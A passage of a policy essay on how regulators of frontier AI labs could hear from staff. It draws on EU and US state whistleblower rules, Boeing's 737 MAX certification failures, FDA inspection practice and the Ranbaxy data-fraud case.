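Staff can report to the regulator without being asked. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send a report and supporting documents in any EU language. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), this includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Reporters can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This makes the tool more useful than a one-way form, because the Office can ask an anonymous engineer which version of the model the team used.

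Access to the tool doesn't guarantee legal protection. *Article 87*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the AI Act. The Directive forbids retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. It lets them go to an authority without telling their employer first, and an employer that later dismisses them has to prove it had another reason. But it protects only people whose work relationship falls under EU law, as the Future of Life Institute explains in a guide for potential whistleblowers. A researcher in a lab's Dublin office qualifies, but the Directive probably won't protect a colleague in San Francisco who sends the same report through the same tool if the company finds out.

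The Directive is also about breaches of law, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous has to connect the danger to a rule. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of inadequate cybersecurity around a model with systemic risk, which would violate Article 55. Making this connection would be harder for an employee with doubts about a model that the lab uses only internally, because it is less clear how far the Act applies before a lab puts a model on the market. This matters because the employees in the November Axios report were worried about unreleased models.

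Employees should also know what can happen to a document after they upload it. If the Commission moves towards a fine and sends the company its preliminary findings, the company gains access to the case file. Under the European Commission's July regulation, a limited number of the company's outside lawyers and experts can see documents without redactions, but they may not pass anything on to the company. Anyone who supplied a document voluntarily is treated as having agreed to this access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, if the harm to the person who submitted it would outweigh the company's need for it, and the Directive separately protects a whistleblower's identity. Those safeguards ought to be enough, but nobody has yet tested how they work together, and a memo that only four people at a lab have seen can identify its source even with the name removed.

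The Commission could act quickly on a good report. The same regulation lets it keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, before it opens formal proceedings, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The Office could also use a report to decide which documents to demand and which tests to repeat.

### The three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template shared by California, New York and Illinois. Large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and tell the state about serious incidents. The state mainly receives documents that the companies have prepared.

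California's SB 53 also protects "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for disclosing a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use contracts or policies to prevent such disclosures. The bar for danger is high, since a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill, which included these protections (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

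Covered employees can take their concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The company sends its incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services. An employee's account may therefore reach a different office from the company's, and somebody needs to compare the two.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees. The company must give the employee who reported a monthly update and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. This process could get a concern past an obstructive manager to the board, but it does not bring the concern to the state.

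The definition of a covered employee excludes all contractors and many employees who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who maintains the training computers. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but it gives much less protection to one who reports a danger that no law forbids.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, appears to have no whistleblower clause, so staff must rely on section 740 of the state's labour law. That section protects current and former employees, and many contractors, who tell a public body about a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They normally have to try to tell the employer first. New York protects a wider group of people than SB 53 does, but many of them have to reveal themselves to the company. The legislature had also passed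 a requirement for outside audits, but it was dropped from the Act after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois became the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audit duty takes effect later than most of the Act (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Only the state Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

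The Illinois Act also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine describes the whistleblower duties that set Illinois apart from the other two states as internal, so a regulator shouldn't assume that concerns reported through these channels will reach it.

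The audit may reveal more of what staff know. An auditor checking whether a lab tested the version it released can ask the person who loaded the model. However, the lab hires the auditor, who measures the lab against the lab's own framework. If the lab never promised in that framework to test the final version, even an honest auditor may have nothing to report. How much the audit reveals will depend largely on whether auditors can choose whom they interview and whether what staff tell them reaches the Attorney General.

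### The federal bill and the threat to state laws

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors in every state who report to a federal regulator or law-enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, Congress or their own superiors. The bill covers reports of breaches of federal law in the development or use of AI, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The clause on dangers matters most because there are few federal AI rules for a lab to break.

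Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill offers no rewards, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial tips, and it gives no agency a new power to question a lab. It went to the Senate committee that handles labour matters. It will lapse and need to be reintroduced unless Congress enacts it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

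The federal government has put more effort into removing state AI laws than into adding its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; only Congress or a court can displace one. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still described the three state laws as essentially a national framework, even without federal action. This autumn New York opened its registration portal and California published plans for stricter rules, which suggests that both states still expect to enforce their laws.

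The staff protections therefore appear to remain in force for now. If Congress pre-empts the state laws, employees should check how the federal text treats employment law, because California put its whistleblower clause in its Labor Code, separate from its safety rules.

### One doubt, five employees

Suppose a lab publishes a reassuring score for biological-weapons risk, and five people separately realise that the score came from tests of an earlier version of the model.

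| Who notices | Protected route to an authority | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator in San Francisco | California Attorney General, under SB 53 | Needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the Act or that the danger is catastrophic |
| Infrastructure engineer in San Francisco | A state or federal agency, under California's general whistleblower law | Needs to point to a breach of law |
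| Contract tester in San Francisco | None under SB 53 | The Act covers only employees |
| Engineer in New York | A public body, under section 740 | Normally has to try to tell the employer first |
| Researcher in Dublin | EU AI Office, under the Whistleblower Directive | Needs to connect the doubt to the AI Act |

The two San Francisco employees could argue that the lab broke the law, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But they might not win, because the law excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The Dublin researcher has a somewhat easier case, since testing the wrong version looks like a failure to evaluate the model properly. All five can use the AI Office's anonymous inbox, but the three in San Francisco and the one in New York would mostly be relying on the company never identifying them.

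If none of them comes forward, a regulator can use only its powers over the company. The AI Office can send the coordinator a precise question, backed by the threat of a fine, and can test the model without the coordinator's help. California can read what the lab files. But neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules on models would let an official choose one of the five and ask her what happened. The Office could question the Dublin researcher while inspecting one of the lab's products, but only on the subject of the inspection, and her manager might be in the room.

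## Giving company engineers a direct line to the regulator: Boeing and the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has closer ties to company engineers than any AI law provides for. It authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to decide, on the government's behalf, whether parts meet the safety rules, while they stay on the company's payroll. At Boeing, several of these employees knew of problems with the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found no evidence that they told the FAA, although they are the company employees a regulator would most expect to pass on a safety concern.

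### How manufacturers came to certify their own aircraft

The FAA has to approve every new airliner design before it enters service, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it has delegated some of the work for more than fifty years, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A company engineer designs a component and writes up how it complies with the rules. A colleague authorized to act for the FAA reviews the write-up and, if satisfied, makes a formal finding of compliance. The FAA then reviews these findings according to risk and issues the certificate.

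There is a good case for letting manufacturers approve certification work on their own aircraft, because the people who know most about a new wing usually work for the company that designed it. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. A government with few AI specialists might reasonably want a similar arrangement.

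The trouble came partly from a change in who managed the authorised engineers. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt with FAA specialists in their field. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it finished phasing in four years later. The FAA now authorises a company, which runs a unit of employees who do the checking. Boeing called these employees authorised representatives during the MAX programme and calls them unit members today. The new system greatly reduced the FAA's part in approving them, as the Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2011. An engineer with a doubt would now naturally take it to the company managers who ran the unit, and they might not pass it on to the FAA.

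The FAA also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX programme went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. An international review counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, only six of them senior, and about 1,500 authorised representatives. There were more than 60 representatives for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work, so few of them can have known many representatives well enough to hear about a worry in casual conversation.

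### What Boeing staff knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring its angle to the oncoming air. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

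Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee used interviews and some 600,000 pages of records to reconstruct what individual employees knew. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. Boeing cited the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it had no record of sharing those documents with the FAA and that no rule required it to.

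In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

Some representatives raised concerns, but only inside Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted these concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. In both crashes, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control.

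In March 2016, two senior managers, including chief project engineer Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's stabiliser further at low speeds. Teal later told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used only one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found its failure catastrophic. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. So an FAA official who asked Teal that month for a full and honest account of MCAS would not have learned any of these facts.

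A separate problem was that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing reported this to its software supplier in August 2017. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the fix until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. Boeing blamed the supplier, but the committee found that Boeing itself had tested and approved the software in 2015. By the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the faulty alert.

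### Concealment, silence and messages that went astray

| What someone at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot had found an MCAS failure catastrophic | Nothing, as far as the House committee could find | No rule required Boeing to share it |
| Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of an older system | No sign that the representative who agreed reported the plan | Boeing wanted to avoid extra certification and training |
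| A representative doubted that pilots could handle repeated activation | Nothing from that representative | Colleagues dismissed the doubt |
| The redesign had made MCAS more powerful | Some FAA officials knew, but those deciding on pilot training did not | Concealment by two Boeing pilots, as Boeing admitted, and poor communication inside the FAA |
| The sensor alert did not work on most planes | Nothing until after the first crash | Boeing chose to wait for a later software update |

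The redesign led to a criminal case. Boeing's technical pilots were its contacts with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed, so they were effectively coordinators. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

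In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. According to the agreed facts, the pilots discovered in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the FAA, and did not correct the record. On that account, the information had probably not reached the pilots when Boeing made its request in March, but their silence after November was concealment. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022, however, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him in the dark. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the settlement, then agreed to drop the case, and a judge dismissed it in November 2025.

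The settlement also recorded that other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider use of MCAS to the FAA officials checking whether the plane was airworthy. The FAA therefore had information that its training group lacked. The House committee likewise blamed poor communication between the FAA's offices. Speaking to more engineers does little for a regulator if the official who hears about a change never tells the official whose decision depends on it.

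The inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, came out in early 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process but that the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. This partly supports Boeing's claim that it certified the plane in line with the rules. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

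A channel hides a concern only if the regulator has asked a question that covers it, so much of what Boeing's representatives kept to themselves was not hidden. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee concedes that not every case broke FAA rules or guidance, and it criticises the FAA for not asking enough questions. The question "Has any test of this system produced a result that your staff rated catastrophic?" would have covered the 2012 simulator session, but officials who don't yet know that a system is dangerous may not think to ask it.

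The representatives could have made up for this, because they worked for both the FAA and Boeing and knew things that nobody at the agency would have thought to ask about. But they had no duty to volunteer what they knew. An AI regulator that gives lab employees a similar role should impose that duty, at least for any safety objection that an employee has raised and the company has rejected. Such a duty would have covered the representative whose colleagues dismissed the doubts in June 2016.

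The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report after two crashes and looked for warnings that had led to no action. The report does not count the concerns that Boeing's representatives passed on, or the faults that the FAA fixed as a result, so it can't show how often the system failed. But it shows that the system could fail for years on a single piece of software while several people authorized to act for the FAA knew something was wrong.

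### Pressure on Boeing's engineers and on the FAA's

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee got the results from a whistleblower. These results are poor for a group whose job depends on independence, even though they exclude people who did not reply and "undue pressure" might mean a threat or just a manager who asks too often about a deadline.

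FAA staff had similar worries. A contractor surveyed the agency's aviation safety organisation and produced a draft report in February 2020. Among the respondents, 49% believed the FAA would not address safety concerns or incidents, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason employees don't report them. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 54% thought the FAA delegated inappropriately and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. A Boeing engineer who phoned the FAA with a concern could easily have reached someone who doubted the agency would act on it.

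Those doubts had some basis, since FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Some whistleblowers went to Congress instead. The Senate Commerce Committee began hearing from them in April 2019, weeks after the second crash, and later concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

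FAA staff had also warned about delegation before the MAX entered service. In February 2017, three unions representing them objected to a plan they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a large financial incentive will always make the right findings about its own product. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they also pointed out that audits months or years later were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature. The FAA went ahead with its reorganisation that July.

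### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, was meant to restore contact between the FAA and individual engineers. Its provisions are now part of Title 49 (Transportation) of the U.S. Code.

Under the Act, a company that designs aircraft has needed FAA approval since January 2022 for each new member of the unit that does the checking. According to the U.S. Code, the FAA has 30 days to decide, can withdraw its approval later, and may not hand the decision back to the company. But the company still nominates the candidates, and the FAA's criteria of technical skill, knowledge of the rules and "good moral character" don't show whether someone will stand up to a manager.

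Unit members at the makers of large airliners and their engines also get FAA safety advisers, who must talk to them regularly, explain FAA policy and monitor their work. This is perhaps the most useful change, because it gives engineers someone to talk to before anything has gone wrong. If the representative who had doubts in June 2016 had been due to speak to an adviser that week, the subject might have come up without anyone having to become a whistleblower.

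The Act also forbids the company and the FAA from blocking communication between unit members and FAA staff. This protects a unit member who wants to call the FAA, but it doesn't require anyone to call. Because the rule covers only unit members, an ordinary Boeing engineer who noticed a fault would have to find a unit member willing to pass it on, or rely on the whistleblower laws.

Supervisors at airliner manufacturers now face civil penalties for interfering with a unit member's work, but the Act defines interference narrowly. The definition covers giving unit members other duties that conflict with their FAA work, and "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence them improperly (FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*). It may well not cover a manager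 quietly giving an inconvenient engineer a smaller pay rise.

Congress gave engineers a direct line to the FAA for technical questions but sent complaints about their bosses through the company. A unit member who experiences interference has to report it to a company office, which investigates and then reports to the FAA. The member can also call the FAA about the interference, and nobody may forbid it. An AI law should instead let the employee go to the regulator first, and let the company investigate at the same time if the employee agrees.

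Congress also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had told the FAA to delegate fully to companies unless it found a safety reason not to. A later amendment requires recurrent training for unit members, including on how to report safety concerns (*49 U.S.C. § 44736*). The FAA says in *Certification Reform Efforts* that it has told its staff to review every new unit member at these companies, and that its new office overseeing delegation has permanent staff.

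### What the expert panel heard in 2024

The Act also ordered an independent review by a panel that included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers. The panel could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. It worked for a year and published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

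For part of its work, the panel relied on two coordinators named by Boeing. Every request went through them, and they supplied more than 4,000 pages of documents and arranged the logistics for interviews. The panel then conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour, and examined seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Such a briefing can be a harmless explanation of employees' rights, but it also reminds them that the company is paying attention.

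The interviews still contradicted the paperwork. For example, Boeing had reorganised the unit in 2021 so that its members no longer reported to the managers whose designs they were checking. The panel accepted that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The panel could have learned from documents and a coordinator that Boeing had announced the change, but it had to talk to engineers to find out how fully Boeing had carried it out.

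The panel also found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. Some unit members reported that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or their assignments changed without their asking. Their company supervisors took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the unit were working, but Boeing did not provide any.

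Boeing's internal reporting system, Speak Up, was meant to give employees another way to raise concerns. Employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. But managers did not consistently enter what they heard into the company's safety system, and a manager could end up investigating a report from their own team. Koenig (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, used the panel's word "disconnect" to describe the resulting gap between senior management and workers. These findings come from interviews, not a random sample, so they can't show what share of unit members had suffered retaliation.

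The direct line also had drawbacks. The FAA's panel heard that agency staff who got on well with unit members had started asking them about suppliers, quality control and other matters outside the members' authority. The panel told the FAA to stop pressing them for such information because it considered those matters the responsibility of Boeing or the FAA itself. A unit member who becomes the FAA's general informant may also get less cooperation from colleagues and give poor answers about things they don't work on. But a complete ban on such conversations would have stopped some useful ones. A regulator would do better to let employees volunteer anything, while directing its own demands to the person or company responsible for the subject.

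The ban on interference also discouraged some ordinary technical discussion. Unit members and the engineers whose designs they checked told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. A lab whose safety testers answered to a regulator might have the same problem, with developers avoiding the people who could spot a mistake early.

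The FAA did not always back the engineers it had authorised. Agency staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more work to do.

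### The door plug and the workers without a direct line

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate manufacturers, found that the four bolts meant to hold this "door plug" in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal or put the bolts back.

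The NTSB wanted to talk to the people who had done the work, but two months after the accident its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that Boeing had still not given her the names of the roughly 25 people on the door team. Boeing replied that it had named some employees early on, including door specialists, and had supplied the full list once investigators asked for it. It also said that it could not hand over a record of the removal if nobody had made one. Both accounts of the requests may be accurate. An investigator who asks for "the people with relevant information" lets the company decide who they are, a problem that starting with a staff list avoids.

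Homendy then worried that the public argument over names would frighten workers away from her investigators. The 2020 Act guarantees contact with the FAA only to unit members, so it did not help the door team. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) had already called the FAA's processes for overseeing Boeing's factories "not effective". The FAA was not using data to decide what to audit, and weaknesses in its systems also affected how it handled allegations of undue pressure, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). Employees may take a real risk when they report pressure, so an agency that opens a direct line needs staff and a procedure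 to handle their reports.

The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authority to certify its own work for three years from June 2025. That September it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalties and working to strengthen its safety culture. If the allegation is right, the new law had not prevented this kind of pressure, but this time the FAA found out about it without a crash prompting it to look at that particular plane.

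## Questioning staff during an inspection: drug factories and medical laboratories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can often find out for itself who does the work in a drug factory, whereas the door-plug investigators had to ask Boeing. Its investigators go to the person running a machine and ask what they are doing. The investigator chooses whom to question, as in a private interview, but a company escort is usually close enough to hear the answer. The FDA carried out more than 17,000 inspections of all kinds in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Miller and Zeta's *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, so both investigators and companies have plenty of experience with them.

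### From the notice to the written observations

The FDA inspects a drug factory as a routine check, before approving a new product, or because it has reason to suspect a problem. According to the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2025), the investigator arrives, shows credentials to the most senior person on site, hands over a written notice of inspection and explains the purpose of the visit. Managers then normally introduce the plant at an opening meeting. But if someone has complained that workers fill in production records after the event, the manual suggests going to the production floor first, because a half-hour presentation would give the workers time to complete the records.

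The manual tells investigators to "readily accept" any offer of an escort. It also recommends walking through the plant early to see how people work and decide what to inspect more closely.

Many large manufacturers run their side of an inspection from two rooms. The investigator sits in the front room with a note-taker and a host, often from the quality department. When the investigator asks for a document or a person, the note-taker passes the request to the back room. Staff there find the document, check it for problems, log the copy and brief the expert who will explain it. Good back-room staff can produce a two-year-old production record in ten minutes. Having two rooms also lets several people discuss an answer before the investigator hears it, much as a coordinator's reviewers do with a letter. Companies can get advice on handling inspections. The *Food Inspection Manual* (2018), a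 guide for food companies, includes training material for employees who deal with inspectors, explains what inspectors may legally demand, and has a section on the company's own report afterwards.

FDA investigators discuss their findings with managers during the inspection, daily if possible. At the end, they give managers a written list of significant problems, known as Form 483. Each observation should explain who did what, when and how often, but the manual discourages naming individuals. Investigators can use a job title or initials instead, though these could still identify someone who is the only operator on the night shift.

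### What the law makes employees answer

US law gives FDA investigators better access to what a drug factory contains than to what its employees know. Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets them enter a factory at reasonable times and inspect everything that bears on whether the drugs are lawful, including "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities". It doesn't expressly require anyone to answer questions, or give investigators the right that workplace-safety inspectors have to speak to workers in private. Under the FDA's manual, a company does not refuse an inspection merely by withholding information that no law or regulation requires it to provide. But knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something material is a crime.

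To make companies cooperate with inspections, Congress changed the law in 2012 so that a drug counts as adulterated, and is therefore illegal to sell, if the factory that made it "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains how the agency interprets those words.

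| What the company does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Leaves the investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary records or people | May be a delay |
| Sends staff home and claims that the plant isn't producing anything | May be a denial |
| Refuses access to people who work at the site | May be limiting the inspection |
| Removes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over | May be limiting the inspection |
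| Provides an escort | Investigators should accept |
| Rehearses staff before they meet the investigator | The guidance does not mention it |
| Lets a manager answer for an operator who is present | The guidance does not mention it |

The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA considers reasonable explanations, such as the right people not being immediately available when an investigator arrives unannounced. But even a company that fully follows the guidance can put a manager beside each employee who speaks to an investigator.

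Section 704 also exempts most personnel data and some research data from FDA inspection. An investigator can check a technician's qualifications but generally can't check whether her bosses cut her pay after she complained. AI labs would probably ask for a similar exemption for research. Lawmakers should refuse, because much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from research.

British law puts more direct pressure on the individual than American law does. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects drug manufacturers under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which make it an offence to withhold, without reasonable cause, information that an inspector reasonably requires. An MHRA inspection otherwise largely resembles an American one. The agency normally announces routine visits but can arrive without notice, company staff accompany the inspectors, and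 the inspectors present their findings at a closing meeting. They also grade each finding as critical, major or other, whereas findings on the American Form 483 are ungraded. Neither country's inspectors routinely send the escort away while an operator answers questions.

### Asking the person who does the work

Operators often know things about how a process runs in practice that a prepared expert does not. Suppose a written procedure requires a temperature check every fifteen minutes. The process engineer can accurately explain why that interval was chosen. But if the investigator asks the operator how she manages the checks while unloading a second machine, she may reply that she writes them all down at the end of the shift, and she might not think of this as an admission. An investigator will therefore learn more by saying "Show me what you do when the reading is too high" than by asking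 "Do you follow the procedure?", because nearly everyone answers yes to that question.

The same approach should work at an AI lab. The head of evaluations can explain why a biological-weapons test is sound, but if an inspector asks the engineer who runs it to open yesterday's results and go through them, she might mention that a third of the attempts crashed and that she leaves those out. The regulator would need to send someone who can understand the results. The FDA can add chemists, microbiologists and other specialists to its inspection teams for much the same reason.

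Companies prepare their staff for these conversations, usually telling them to be truthful, answer only the question, never guess, and not fill a silence. Lawyers give witnesses the same sensible advice, but an engineer who follows it won't mention the crashed attempts unless the inspector asks about crashes.

A company can also substitute one employee for another. An investigator who asks for "someone who runs the tablet press" may get the supervisor who trained the operators, and a company that knows the date of the visit can put its most articulate operator on that shift. Investigators can avoid this by using records to choose whom to question. Drug manufacturers have to record who performed each significant step of a batch, so an investigator can pick a step and ask for that person. Test logs at an AI lab should likewise show which account started a run, so a regulator that reads the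 log first can ask for the engineer by name.

Companies still have good reasons to provide escorts and experts. An escort keeps visitors safe and stops them from contaminating the product. The FDA's own manual tells investigators to stay out of sterile rooms except in extraordinary circumstances. An operator who has run one machine for six months may also give a confident but wrong account of what happens to the tablets next, and that account could end up on a Form 483 that competitors and investors can read. An expert can quickly correct the mistake, and an escort's notes give the company its own record of what the operator said. But the investigator can let the operator speak first, record the answer, and then add the correction, as EU competition inspectors do.

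### Ranbaxy: lies in the paperwork

Ranbaxy was an Indian company that made generic drugs, many of them for the US market. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) recounts that on 18 August 2004 Dinesh Thakur, who managed Ranbaxy's research information, met his boss, Rajinder Kumar, the head of research and development. Kumar had a World Health Organization report on Vimta, a contractor that ran clinical tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS medicine. The WHO's inspector had found extensive fraud at Vimta, according to *Capping a scandal* (The Week, 2019). Kumar wanted to know how far Ranbaxy could trust its own data.

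Thakur found that it couldn't. He reported that scientists had used cheaper, lower-quality ingredients and manipulated test settings. They had also bought the brand-name drugs and used them in place of Ranbaxy's own versions to win FDA approval, according to Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013). In late 2004 Kumar presented the results to the chief executive and a subcommittee of the board, telling them that Ranbaxy had lied to regulators and falsified data on more than 200 products.

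The company's leaders now had the information the FDA needed. Thakur later said their failure to correct the problems "left me with no choice but to alert healthcare authorities", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). He resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August under a false name. The FDA inspected one of the Indian plants early in 2006 and sent the company a warning letter in June.

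The penalties took much longer. In 2008 the FDA barred about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the US, and in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and stopped reviewing drugs from one plant, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. On 13 May 2013, almost eight years after Thakur first wrote, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for knowingly making false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, which included a $130 million criminal fine, $20 million in forfeiture, and $350 million to settle civil claims by the federal government and the states, according to Skadden's *Takeaways from Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013). Thakur, who had sued the company on the government's behalf, received about $48.6 million of the federal share.

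An operator could have revealed some of the fraud. Ranbaxy admitted giving the FDA false dates for tests of how long its drugs last. Staff had run some tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, instead of months apart, and had kept samples in a refrigerator in the meantime. A table of results would look normal, but an investigator who asked the operator handling the samples to show where she kept them and say when she had last tested one would have had a fair chance of noticing. According to a passage from Eban that Knight Science Journalism quotes, Ranbaxy also had no functioning patient-safety department until 2005, and patients' complaints piled up in boxes. Employees who worked near the boxes presumably knew about them.

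Better questions might not have been enough, though. According to the same passage, executives boasted about who had deceived regulators most artfully, and a technician in a company like that may lie to an investigator to keep her job. Thakur was a colleague whose boss had ordered him to investigate, and he had months to do it, while an FDA investigator typically has about a week and is escorted.

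### Theranos: the laboratory downstairs

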